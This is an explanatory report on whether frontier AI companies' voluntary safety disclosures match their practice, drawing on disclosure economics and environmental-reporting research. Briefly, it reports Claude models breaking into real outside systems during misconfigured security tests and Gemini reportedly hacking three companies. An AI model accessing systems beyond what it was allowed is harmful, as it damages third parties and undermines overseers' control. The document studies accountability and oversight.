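# Do voluntary safety disclosures by AI companies track actual risk practices?

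## What AI companies publish about risk and how it can be checked

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, publish documents about the dangers of those models, called safety disclosures. These documents describe the tests a company ran, the abilities it found and the safeguards it added, such as filters on a model's outputs or protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Outsiders mostly see only the disclosures, because the raw test results, logs and records of decisions stay inside the company. Checking whether a disclosure matches what the company actually does therefore requires evidence from other sources.

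### The kinds of document

The model card is the oldest kind of disclosure. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed it in 2019 as a structured sheet to accompany a model, with headings such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examines ten cards, including those for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and Falcon-180B, a language model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. All ten described the data and the test results. Six gave some assessment of the risks of using the model, one explained measures to make the model more robust, and none explained the model's defences against outside attack. Half of the sample came from cards that earlier studies had praised, so it was not picked to look bad.

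In a frontier safety policy, a company makes commitments before it knows what its next model can do. Most of these policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, "High" and "Critical". METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It reports that OpenAI rates a model "High" on biology and chemistry if the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, the safeguards must be in place during development.

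In a system card, the company reports how one model fared under those rules. It extends the model card to cover the safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers a model that writes and runs code, the first release that the company treated as High on cybersecurity. OpenAI used three tests: hacking puzzles, attacks on real web applications in a sealed environment, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. The model scored 90% on the web applications, compared with 87% for its predecessor, though OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. The company also listed the tests' weaknesses, including that nobody was defending the simulated network. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but applied the safeguards because it could not rule that out. According to the card, the coding agent runs in an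 isolated environment with network access off by default, but users can turn it on.

A company risk report covers the developer's models as a group, including those that only staff use. In February 2026, Anthropic published one of more than a hundred pages on how far its systems pose catastrophic risk. The appendices cover topics such as how the company monitors employees' use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and how it protects model weights. Anthropic redacted one appendix. In the next edition, in August, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing ends that its developer did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The August edition also described an internal model, "Model 2", that Anthropic did not plan to release.

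Anthropic's incident report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A company can write such a report only about an event that it noticed or was told about.

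### What the companies promised to publish

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises at the White House. The fact sheet is preserved as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy texts. The most relevant promise here is to report publicly on each system's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, covering both security risks and social ones such as bias. The fact sheet sets no format for these reports. The companies also promised to have systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, and to protect unreleased weights. The remaining promises were to share information about risks, let outsiders report vulnerabilities, mark AI-generated content, research social harms, and build AI that helps with society's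 greatest problems. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that some of the promises call for outside oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The commitments from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 are much more specific. The British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to them. Each company would publish a safety framework, in effect a frontier safety policy, by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), calls for thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, an account of how the company will stay below them, and a procedure for a model that crosses one. The companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the extreme case. They also agreed to tell outsiders how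 they were carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company judges for itself whether that exception applies, and may later change its approach if it publishes the change and the reasons.

Four more companies joined afterwards, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows that twelve of them had published a policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. GovAI, a research institute, also counts twelve in its 2026 commentary *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Of the other eight, six had published nothing similar (01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu). IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung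 had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which grades companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index*, was still urging Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) to publish a full framework. It also urged Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had not signed at Seoul, to publish one.

The deadline probably had some effect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that the number of companies with such a policy more than doubled in 2025, the year the policies were due. But a published policy can lack what the Seoul text asks for. All twelve policies in METR's December 2025 comparison contain safeguards for released models. Only nine contain capability thresholds (Naver, Cohere and Nvidia have none), eight give conditions for halting development, and seven include an intention to test in a way that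 does not underestimate what the model can do.

In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, promising shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the text is too weak, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. In December, AI companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The deadline makes it easy to check whether they kept this pledge.

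### What "voluntary" still means

Some of this disclosure is now mandatory. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a frontier safety policy and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for AI models places similar requirements on its signatories. Companies still write their own policies, and under SB 53 each developer describes its own thresholds and how it assesses them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains this design as a bargain in which companies, which hold most of the expertise, choose the risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government gets the power to verify. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it cited the flexibility left to developers as one of the bill's merits.

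So these disclosures are voluntary more in what they say than in whether they exist. A cautious company that promises a lot can therefore be more likely to breach its commitments than a less cautious one that promises little. Companies also revise their commitments. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Anyone comparing policy with practice needs the version that was in force at the time.

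### Five ways a disclosure can fail to match practice

The examples in this list are invented.

- The disclosure is missing. A company releases a model in March and never publishes a system card for it.
- It leaves things out. A company reports the nine safety tests with reassuring results and not the tenth.
- It is false. A company writes that outside experts tried the model for two weeks, when no outsider had access to it.
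- Its promise is not kept. A company pledges to repeat its tests every six months and then lets a year go by.
- It is accurate but says little about the real risk. A company correctly reports that its model refuses 99% of a fixed list of harmful requests, and anyone who rewords a request gets an answer.

Some of these failures are much harder to detect than others. If a company promised to publish a document, anyone can check online whether it did. Outsiders can't detect an omission from a published document until they learn what else the company knew. Such an omission can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true.

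Whether an observer can tell that a company has broken a promise depends partly on the wording. Meta wrote in its policy that if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". An observer could in principle catch Meta breaking that promise. In the passage that METR reproduces, xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", and it is hard to see what would count as a breach of that wording. Even one word can change the scope of a commitment. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that, days after publication, the company corrected its restatement of an earlier promise from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". Anthropic said the new wording matched the original commitment, so a reader who relied on the uncorrected card would have held the company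 to a broader promise than it had made.

A company can publish accurate but uninformative results in good faith. OpenAI published results on disallowed content for GPT-5.3-Codex for consistency with its usual practice, but added that it did not believe these conversational tests reflected real-world risk for a coding model. A reader who looked only at the scores would miss that warning, and a company could have published the same scores without it. Judging this kind of mismatch requires working out what a test measures, which takes technical knowledge more than inside information.

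### Where evidence about practice comes from

Later admissions by the company are often the best evidence of a specific fact, since the company has the logs and little reason to invent something embarrassing. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with the models, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites the report's figures of roughly 50,000 people and about 133 million exchanges, which no outsider could have counted. The admission alone does not establish whether the gap amounts to an omission, a false statement or a broken promise, because that depends on what Anthropic had written earlier about what the filters covered.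 Admissions also cannot reveal what a company failed to notice or chose not to disclose.

Outside reviewers can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. METR read non-public material from Anthropic to review the section of its February risk report that argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The risk could still be very low even if the report's argument is inadequate. Companies can also give outsiders access to models. For a separate study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). But a reviewer sees only what the company agrees to show, and the company usually has a say in choosing the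 reviewer. Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026 so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints part of the company's board, can request an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewer. This makes the reviewer somewhat more independent of management, though the selection still starts with the company.

Staff know things that reviewers don't think to ask about, such as who objected to a release and how long a team had for testing. A leaked document can show that a decision was made, and when. But one employee sees only part of a large company and may have a grievance, and readers cannot question an anonymous source. Silence from staff is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because confidentiality agreements and fear of losing a job also keep people quiet. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group ARI, argues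 that the California law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

Victims of an incident have records that the developer does not control. In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, a story listed as a source in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). A hacked company can establish from its own logs when the intrusion began and what the intruder accessed, but not which tests the developer had run beforehand or whether the developer knew of the problem. Victims are identified only when somebody notices the harm, so a count of known incidents is a minimum. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how often the models ran under the same conditions.

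Court filings vary in how much they prove. Future of Life Institute notes that wrongful-death suits against AI companies have multiplied, but a complaint contains only one side's allegations. Internal emails that a court forces a company to hand over are stronger evidence because the company did not write them for the public, and so is testimony under oath, because a witness who lies risks prosecution. Both cover only what the dispute is about, which may be a single user or product feature, and they arrive slowly. If the parties settle early, the public may never see more than the complaint and the company's denial.

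## Why a company discloses some facts and withholds others

A company that has tested a model for dangers can publish every result, publish only the favourable ones, or say nothing. Since about 1980 economists have modelled this choice, mostly for a seller facing customers or a manager facing investors. Their starting point is that, under certain conditions, hiding bad news doesn't work and almost every company reveals what it knows. AI companies don't reveal everything, so some of those conditions must not hold for them.

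### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller whose boxes each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, and the buyers know that the seller knows. The seller may stay silent or make a vague statement, but can't lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller can therefore do no better than state the true number. This holds even for the seller with the strongest motive to mislead, a monopolist who will never meet the same customers again.

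Economists call the process unravelling, because the group of silent sellers shrinks from the top down. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Smith, illustrates it with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, an outsider expects a silent student to have an average of 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing theirs. Once they do, the expected average of a silent student falls to 2.45, and the students above that reveal theirs too. This continues until only the student with the lowest average has nothing to gain by revealing it.

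If AI companies behaved this way, readers would treat a missing test result as the worst possible result, and a law requiring companies to publish would add little to a law against lying. But Grossman assumed that buyers can easily verify every statement. Buyers can count the apples in a box, but they can't easily verify a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", and a company's claim that its model poses very low risk is closer to the doctor's.

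Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can hide them but not misstate them. Milgrom noted that this is a strong assumption, because buyers must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Few readers of a system card could verify such a statement from an AI company.

### When outsiders don't know what the company knows

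Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts even when releasing them would not hurt the firm's future earnings. One answer, which Jung and Kwon developed in 1988, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report.

A simple version for AI safety goes as follows. A model's safety quality, x, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 (very dangerous) and 1 (very safe). With probability p the company holds evidence that reveals x, which it can publish and readers can verify. Otherwise it has no evidence, and it can't prove that it has none. The company wants readers to think as well of the model as possible. If it has evidence, it publishes when x is above the value that readers would assume from silence. Call that cut-off t. The silent companies then fall into two groups:

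- Companies without evidence make up a share 1 − p of all companies, and their average quality is 1/2.
- Companies hiding evidence below the cut-off make up a share pt, and their average quality is t/2.

Readers who hear nothing estimate the average quality across both groups:

[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A company exactly at the cut-off gains nothing either way, so this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

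t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance that the company holds evidence (p) | Cut-off below which it stays silent (t) | Share of silent companies that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

Outsiders can infer more from a company's silence when they are more confident that it ran the tests. If the probability that a company ran them is p = 0.5, most silent companies have no results to report, and the ones with bad results can hide among them. At p = 0.9, about two thirds of the silent companies are hiding results. Readers lower their estimate of all silent companies to 0.24, so companies with middling results prefer to publish.

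A published promise to run tests therefore has an effect even if nobody enforces it. A company whose frontier safety policy commits it to testing every new model has told readers that p is high, so a missing result will look bad. A company that never made the promise can stay silent with less damage to its reputation, which is a reason not to make it. The value of p can also vary by fact. Readers may be nearly certain that a company tested its model's knowledge of biological weapons, because it reported that test for the previous model, but have no idea whether it tried a newer kind of test. The disclosure model would then predict a system card that is fairly complete on familiar tests and selective about the rest.

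### When disclosure is costly

Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling can stop even when everyone knows the company has the evidence, if publishing it is costly. In the example above, suppose p is 1 and publishing costs the company c, measured on the same scale as x. A company at the cut-off t gets t − c if it publishes and t/2 if it doesn't, so t = 2c. If c is 0.1, the worst fifth of companies stay silent, and if c is 0.5 or more, no company publishes.

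A company may withhold a result because making it verifiable takes work, or because a competitor, regulator or litigant might use it. AI companies also have an unusual reason to withhold details, since a full account of how a model helped with a dangerous pathogen could help an attacker. The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold information on both commercial and safety grounds. Readers usually can't tell which reason explains a particular omission, or whether the company is using a legitimate reason to hide an embarrassing result.

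Both obstacles can operate at once. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives an equation that combines them. With this equation, adding a publishing cost of 0.1 to the example with p = 0.9 raises the cut-off from 0.24 to 0.35. The paper then treats both obstacles as a single cost that only the company knows, with a lack of evidence equivalent to an infinite cost of disclosure. It also shows that a cost need not lead to any withholding, contrary to a common belief. If extremely bad outcomes are frequent enough, silence is so alarming that companies may accept the cost of disclosing even poor news. Something similar might happen in AI if readers seriously suspected silent companies of hiding catastrophic dangers.

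Managers publish more bad news than the simple models predict. Bertomeu and colleagues found a substantial amount of it in a sample of company earnings forecasts. They attribute it to disclosure costs that vary between companies and can be negative, for instance when a company is penalised for staying silent. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if they delay. Either motive could explain why Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it had raised its estimate of misalignment risk. That announcement is hard to explain if a company cares only about how good its latest model looks.

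Companies also have options between full disclosure and silence. They can be vague. *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026) notes that newer models of disclosure let managers use ambiguous language, and that explicit falsehoods are relatively rare because of the legal risk. Companies can also rely on readers' limited attention. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k facts about a product, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable ones. Few people read a system card of more than a hundred pages closely, so which results a company puts in the summary or launch announcement may matter more than whether the full document is complete.

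The unravelling argument also depends on the audience agreeing about what counts as good news. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes how a firm may prefer to stay silent when it is unsure what its audience wants. For example, if an AI company's model scores high on a hacking test, a customer who wants a capable coding agent may welcome the result, but a regulator may see it as a reason to delay the release.

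### Revealing successes and hiding failures

Greenwashing means making a company's environmental conduct look better than it is. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define it more narrowly, as publishing favourable facts about environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the unfavourable ones. Unlike earlier models, theirs includes an outsider who punishes a company for disclosing selectively rather than for performing badly.

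In the model, a company has two projects. Each succeeds with probability r, which everyone knows, and a success is worth more to the company than a failure. The manager learns each project's result with probability θ and can publish it or withhold it, but can't lie. If the manager announces one success and says nothing about the other project, an activist investigates and may prove that the manager was hiding a known failure, then impose a penalty such as a boycott. A manager who announces nothing faces no penalty, because the company has claimed no credit.

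Suppose a manager knows of one success and one failure. A success is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and θ is one half. The table compares an average company, whose projects succeed half the time, with a trusted one, whose projects succeed nine times in ten. It shows each company's value after each possible report, once investors have adjusted their expectations. Under the threat, hiding the failure carries an expected penalty of 0.6, for example a 30% chance of losing 2.

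| What the manager reports | Average company, no threat | Average company, under threat | Trusted company, no threat | Trusted company, under threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the success | 1.33 | 0.90 | 1.82 | 1.30 |
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.64 | 1.55 |

Without the threat, both companies announce the success and hide the failure. Under the threat, the average company publishes both results and the trusted company publishes neither. Investors already think well of the trusted company, so announcing a success adds little, and if it says nothing, they mostly assume it has no results yet. Admitting a failure would hurt it badly. The threat stops both companies from greenwashing, but it leaves the public with less information about the trusted company than before.

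Lyon and Maxwell prove more generally that a higher expected penalty always reduces greenwashing. It makes companies with poor prospects and good internal information more likely to disclose everything, and companies with good prospects and poor internal information more likely to "clam up". When the penalty is high enough to rule out half-truths, companies with a mixed record stay silent if their success rate r is above 1/(2 − θ) and disclose in full if it is below. That threshold is about 67% when θ is 0.5 and about 91% when θ is 0.9. As θ approaches 1, every company with a mixed record discloses it in full. This is the unravelling result again, since investors who know that the manager is informed take silence as bad news.

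Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, also finds that a heavier penalty can reduce disclosure, even when the penalty is for withholding information. In the model, a seller must pay damages if buyers later find that the seller withheld an estimate of an asset's value. Higher damages, or a higher chance of being caught, make the seller disclose less often.

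The worry for AI is that a company with a good reputation for safety may publish less if critics attack every gap in its long system card and ignore a rival that published two pages. Critics can still point out the gaps, but this risk suggests they should treat silence at least as harshly as a partial report. The activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model treats silence less harshly.

### When concealment pays

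The decision to hide a known failure comes down to a simple comparison. Concealment pays when

G > qP

where G is the gain from hiding the fact, q is the chance that somebody discovers the concealment and P is the penalty if they do. Suppose that hiding a bad test result lets a company keep a contract worth 10 million dollars, that the chance of discovery is 5%, and that discovery would cost 100 million. The expected penalty is 5 million, so concealment pays. Doubling either the chance of discovery or the penalty brings the company to the point of indifference.

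A company gains less from hiding a failure when investors are suspicious. In the table above, the average company would gain 0.50 by hiding its failure from trusting investors, but only 0.33 if investors know that some companies reporting a single success are also hiding a failure. Suspicion therefore discourages concealment even without punishment, though it also hurts the honest company that has only one result.

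The low chance of discovery is probably the main weakness in deterring AI companies from concealment, since outsiders see so little of their internal records. Even an incident may not expose concealment. Lyon and Maxwell point out that when a project fails, outsiders learn that it failed but not whether the manager knew beforehand. Punishing concealment requires evidence of what the company knew at the time, which nobody can get from a hacking victim's own logs. The size of the penalty depends on what the law treats as a breach and on how customers and staff react.

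### Do safer companies disclose more?

Signalling theory suggests that voluntary safety disclosures do track actual risk practices. Companies with good results want to set themselves apart, so the amount that a company discloses should rise with its actual safety. But under the theory, which goes back to Michael Spence's work in the 1970s, a signal cannot separate good senders from bad ones if it is equally hard for both to send. Wen and Guo (2026) summarise this condition in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, which is about companies that exaggerate their AI capabilities. They argue that generative AI has made it easy for any company to make impressive claims about technology.

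Legitimacy theory predicts roughly the opposite, that the companies under the most suspicion publish the most, because they risk losing the support they need from customers, regulators and the public. After the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, oil companies on average doubled the space for environmental matters in their annual reports, according to a study that Lyon and Maxwell cite. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) describes how a green image helps firms keep the stakeholders they depend on, though it can backfire if people find it untruthful. *When Do Firms Greenwash?* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012) treats selective disclosure as a symbolic response to pressure, in which a firm reports its relatively harmless impacts and appears transparent.

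Signalling theory predicts that the AI developers with the strongest safeguards publish the most detailed system cards and invite the most outside testing. Legitimacy theory predicts that companies disclose much more after an incident, a lawsuit or a critical news story, and that what they add tends to be reassuring. A long incident report fits both theories, since it could come from an unusually candid company or from one that needs to repair its reputation. Length is therefore poor evidence for either theory. Timing is better evidence, and so is content that a careless company would find hard to imitate. A promise to halt development at a capability threshold, for example, should constrain a company more if it expects to cross the threshold unprepared. But if the company can rewrite the promise when the time comes, that constraint mostly disappears, and the promise is little evidence of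 strong safeguards.

Lyon and Maxwell's model explains how studies can find support for both theories. A company with better prospects is more likely to have only successes, which it is willing to announce. But if it ends up with a mixed record, it is more likely than a worse company to keep quiet. Overall, safer companies may disclose more or less than others, depending on how much pressure critics apply.

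### When the company doesn't know the risk itself

All these models assume that a company with evidence knows how good or bad its product is. AI developers often don't. OpenAI's tests, for example, left it unsure whether GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold. A company in that position can publish everything it has and still leave readers badly misinformed. It also can't weigh gain against expected penalty for a danger it never found.

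This also weakens the signalling prediction. Suppose one company runs ten demanding tests and finds two serious problems, while another runs two easy tests and finds none. If both publish everything, the second looks safer. A reader would have to judge how hard each company looked before drawing conclusions from what it found.

A company may also choose not to learn about its risks. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company gains nothing by installing a system to measure its environmental impact. If the system finds a failure, the manager would have been better off without it, because investors who know about the system no longer attribute the manager's silence to ignorance. Lyon and Maxwell acknowledge that their model leaves out the practical benefits of measurement. These are large for AI companies, which need to know what their AI models do to sell and control them. The incentive to avoid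 testing should be strongest for tests with little commercial use, such as whether an AI model could help a novice produce a pathogen.

The formula for the cut-off sets the quality of companies without evidence at one half, which is average. That is reasonable if they lack evidence because of bad luck. But if some of them skipped a test because they expected a bad result, the companies that disclose nothing are worse on average than the formula implies, and readers should lower their estimate of each one.

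## What research on environmental reporting found

It is unclear from theory whether safer companies disclose more, and frontier AI is too new to have produced much data on the question. Pollution data go back further. Since 1987, the US Environmental Protection Agency has collected yearly reports from factories on their releases of more than two hundred toxic chemicals. Researchers have compared those figures, and others like them, with the same companies' voluntary disclosures.

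### Pollution and the amount companies disclose

Patten found in 2002 that US companies with worse environmental performance disclosed more about the environment, according to Jorgensen and Soderstrom (2007). Legitimacy theory predicts this, since the companies under most suspicion have the most to explain. *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Clarkson, Li and colleagues, 2008) examined 191 companies from the five most polluting US industries and found instead that the cleaner ones disclosed more, as signalling theory predicts.

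Differences in what the researchers counted probably explain much of the conflict. Clarkson and colleagues scored only voluntary disclosures, using an index based on the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes standards for sustainability reports. Heavy polluters tend to have to report more, such as the cost of cleaning up a site, so a count that includes required statements can make them look unusually open. They may also write more without revealing more. Sustainability Reports' *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most, Says New Study from UofT's Rotman School* describes research by some of the same team on companies that bad press had shamed into disclosing. These companies tended to give more "soft" information, which outsiders can't easily verify.

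Both findings could therefore be right if polluting companies write more and cleaner companies publish more information that others can check. Clarkson and colleagues found patterns in their own data that only the rival theory explained. The dispute continued with *Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010), which reports that the companies with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to have higher toxic releases and worse records of complying with environmental law. A review, *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, links such contradictions to inconsistent measures of performance.

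Outside checks seem to make disclosures more accurate. According to *Climate disclosure in financial statements*, what EU companies wrote about climate in their audited accounts matched their actual exposure to climate risk more closely than their largely voluntary statements elsewhere did.

Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou measured whether companies selectively report flattering facts, which is closer to greenwashing. Their 2016 paper, *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, covers 4,750 listed companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They used estimates from the research firm Trucost of which pollutants a company's business emits and how much damage each one does.

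A 2014 draft by Marquis and Toffel gives the example of a railway company with 27 relevant pollutants. The company publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%, but those 22 cause only 51% of its environmental damage. Its score for selective disclosure is the difference, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A company that publishes everything or nothing scores zero, though leaving out the companies that published nothing barely changed the results.

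Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed. A company one standard deviation worse on environmental damage scored nearly half a standard deviation lower on selective disclosure. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, attribute this to scrutiny. On their account, heavy polluters have more to gain in reputation from hiding damage, but regulators and campaigners watch them more closely, and the scrutiny has the stronger effect. The pattern was stronger in countries with more environmental groups per head and in countries with stronger civil liberties, which supports this explanation. Neither factor detectably changed how selective the average company was.

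Trucost based its damage estimates on a company's revenue in each of 464 industries, so a company's score depends heavily on what business it is in and less on how carefully it runs that business. The study is therefore good evidence that conspicuous companies are less selective in what they disclose, but weaker evidence about careless companies.

### A voluntary code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. It listed more than a hundred management practices, such as an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but did not specify how much companies had to reduce. Each company set its own targets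 and sent the association a yearly self-assessment signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that ignored the programme, but by 2000 it had never done so.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program reduced pollution faster than other chemical companies. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They added up each facility's emissions of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what was typical for its size and line of business.

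Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, which in effect compares a company with itself before and after it joined. The data therefore don't establish that the programme made members worse, but they give no sign that it made them better. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, improvement sped up among non-members but not among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outside attention towards the companies that hadn't joined.

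In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised parts of this analysis. Few companies joined or left during the period, so the before-and-after comparison rests on few cases. The output figures were also unreliable, since a plant whose production fell by 20% might report the ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

Their method addresses the problem that companies choose whether to join Responsible Care. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then becomes cheaper for Dow, but its Louisiana plant has no new reason of its own to pollute less. If Dow joins and that plant's pollution then changes, membership is the likely cause. In an early draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to output any more than comparable plants did. In several versions of the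 analysis, members' plants became 7–9% more polluting relative to the others.

The industry responded in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Neither study covers those changes. Their results apply to codes that companies write for themselves and nobody outside checks, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their conclusion to such codes.

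### More reports, less substance

In economics, cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice to make and binds nobody. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) looked for it in the annual reports of companies in the MSCI World index, which tracks large listed companies in rich countries. They trained a language model to separate precise climate commitments, such as a pledge to cut emissions by 30% by 2030, from imprecise ones, such as a pledge to support the energy transition. The sample was 14,584 reports from 2010 to 2020, according to the 2022 working paper by Leippold, Bingler and colleagues.

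Companies that made voluntary climate disclosures tended to have more cheap talk in their annual reports. Only targeted engagement, in which an initiative presses particular companies directly, was associated with less. Cheap talk was also associated with higher emissions, according to a summary of the study. These associations don't prove that joining a voluntary scheme makes a company vaguer, because companies with something to hide may be keener to join. The working paper described engagement as reducing cheap talk, but the published abstract mentions only an association.

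In a similar study, *What Do Sustainability Disclosures Disclose?*, Kim, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyze more than 15,000 sustainability documents from over 2,100 US companies, dated 1998 to 2023. For each document they measured how specific the sentences were, how many contained numbers, how much bad news appeared, and the "fluff" ratio, which is the share of sentences that are vague or promotional. Trellis' *More fluff in sustainability reports, study finds* gives the example "Our aim is to be a leader in the industry".

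The number of companies publishing reports rose sharply after 2015, as did the number following voluntary frameworks, which are published guidelines on what a report should cover. Meanwhile, the average report became less specific, less quantitative and fluffier, although it contained more tables and figures. Newcomers with thin reports account for part of the decline, but Kim notes that specificity and quantitative content also fell at companies that had been reporting for years. Long-standing reporters write more concrete reports, but mostly because the companies that started early were different to begin with; experience itself made little difference.

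The frameworks had mixed results. After companies adopted GRI's framework, their reports had more tables but a lower density of numbers. Adopting the framework of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures was associated with less fluff and more bad news. Many companies used more than one framework. In 2022, more than 80% of the reports that followed GRI's standards also followed those of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, although GRI's were not designed to match them.

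Kim attributes the pattern to a difference between clear-cut standards and matters of judgement. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report or adopted a named framework, so silence is embarrassing and companies quickly comply, as in the unravelling argument. Public pressure has less effect on how specific or candid a report is, because that is harder to judge and people disagree about what good disclosure on a given topic looks like.

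A more charitable reading of the fluff is that companies disclosing more data also need more text to explain methods and assumptions, as Maximilian Müller, an accounting researcher at the University of Cologne, told Trellis. The numbers might all still be there but be harder to find. That could explain a falling share of sentences with numbers, though it is a weaker explanation for the increase in sentences about being an industry leader.

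### What happened to the climate targets for 2020

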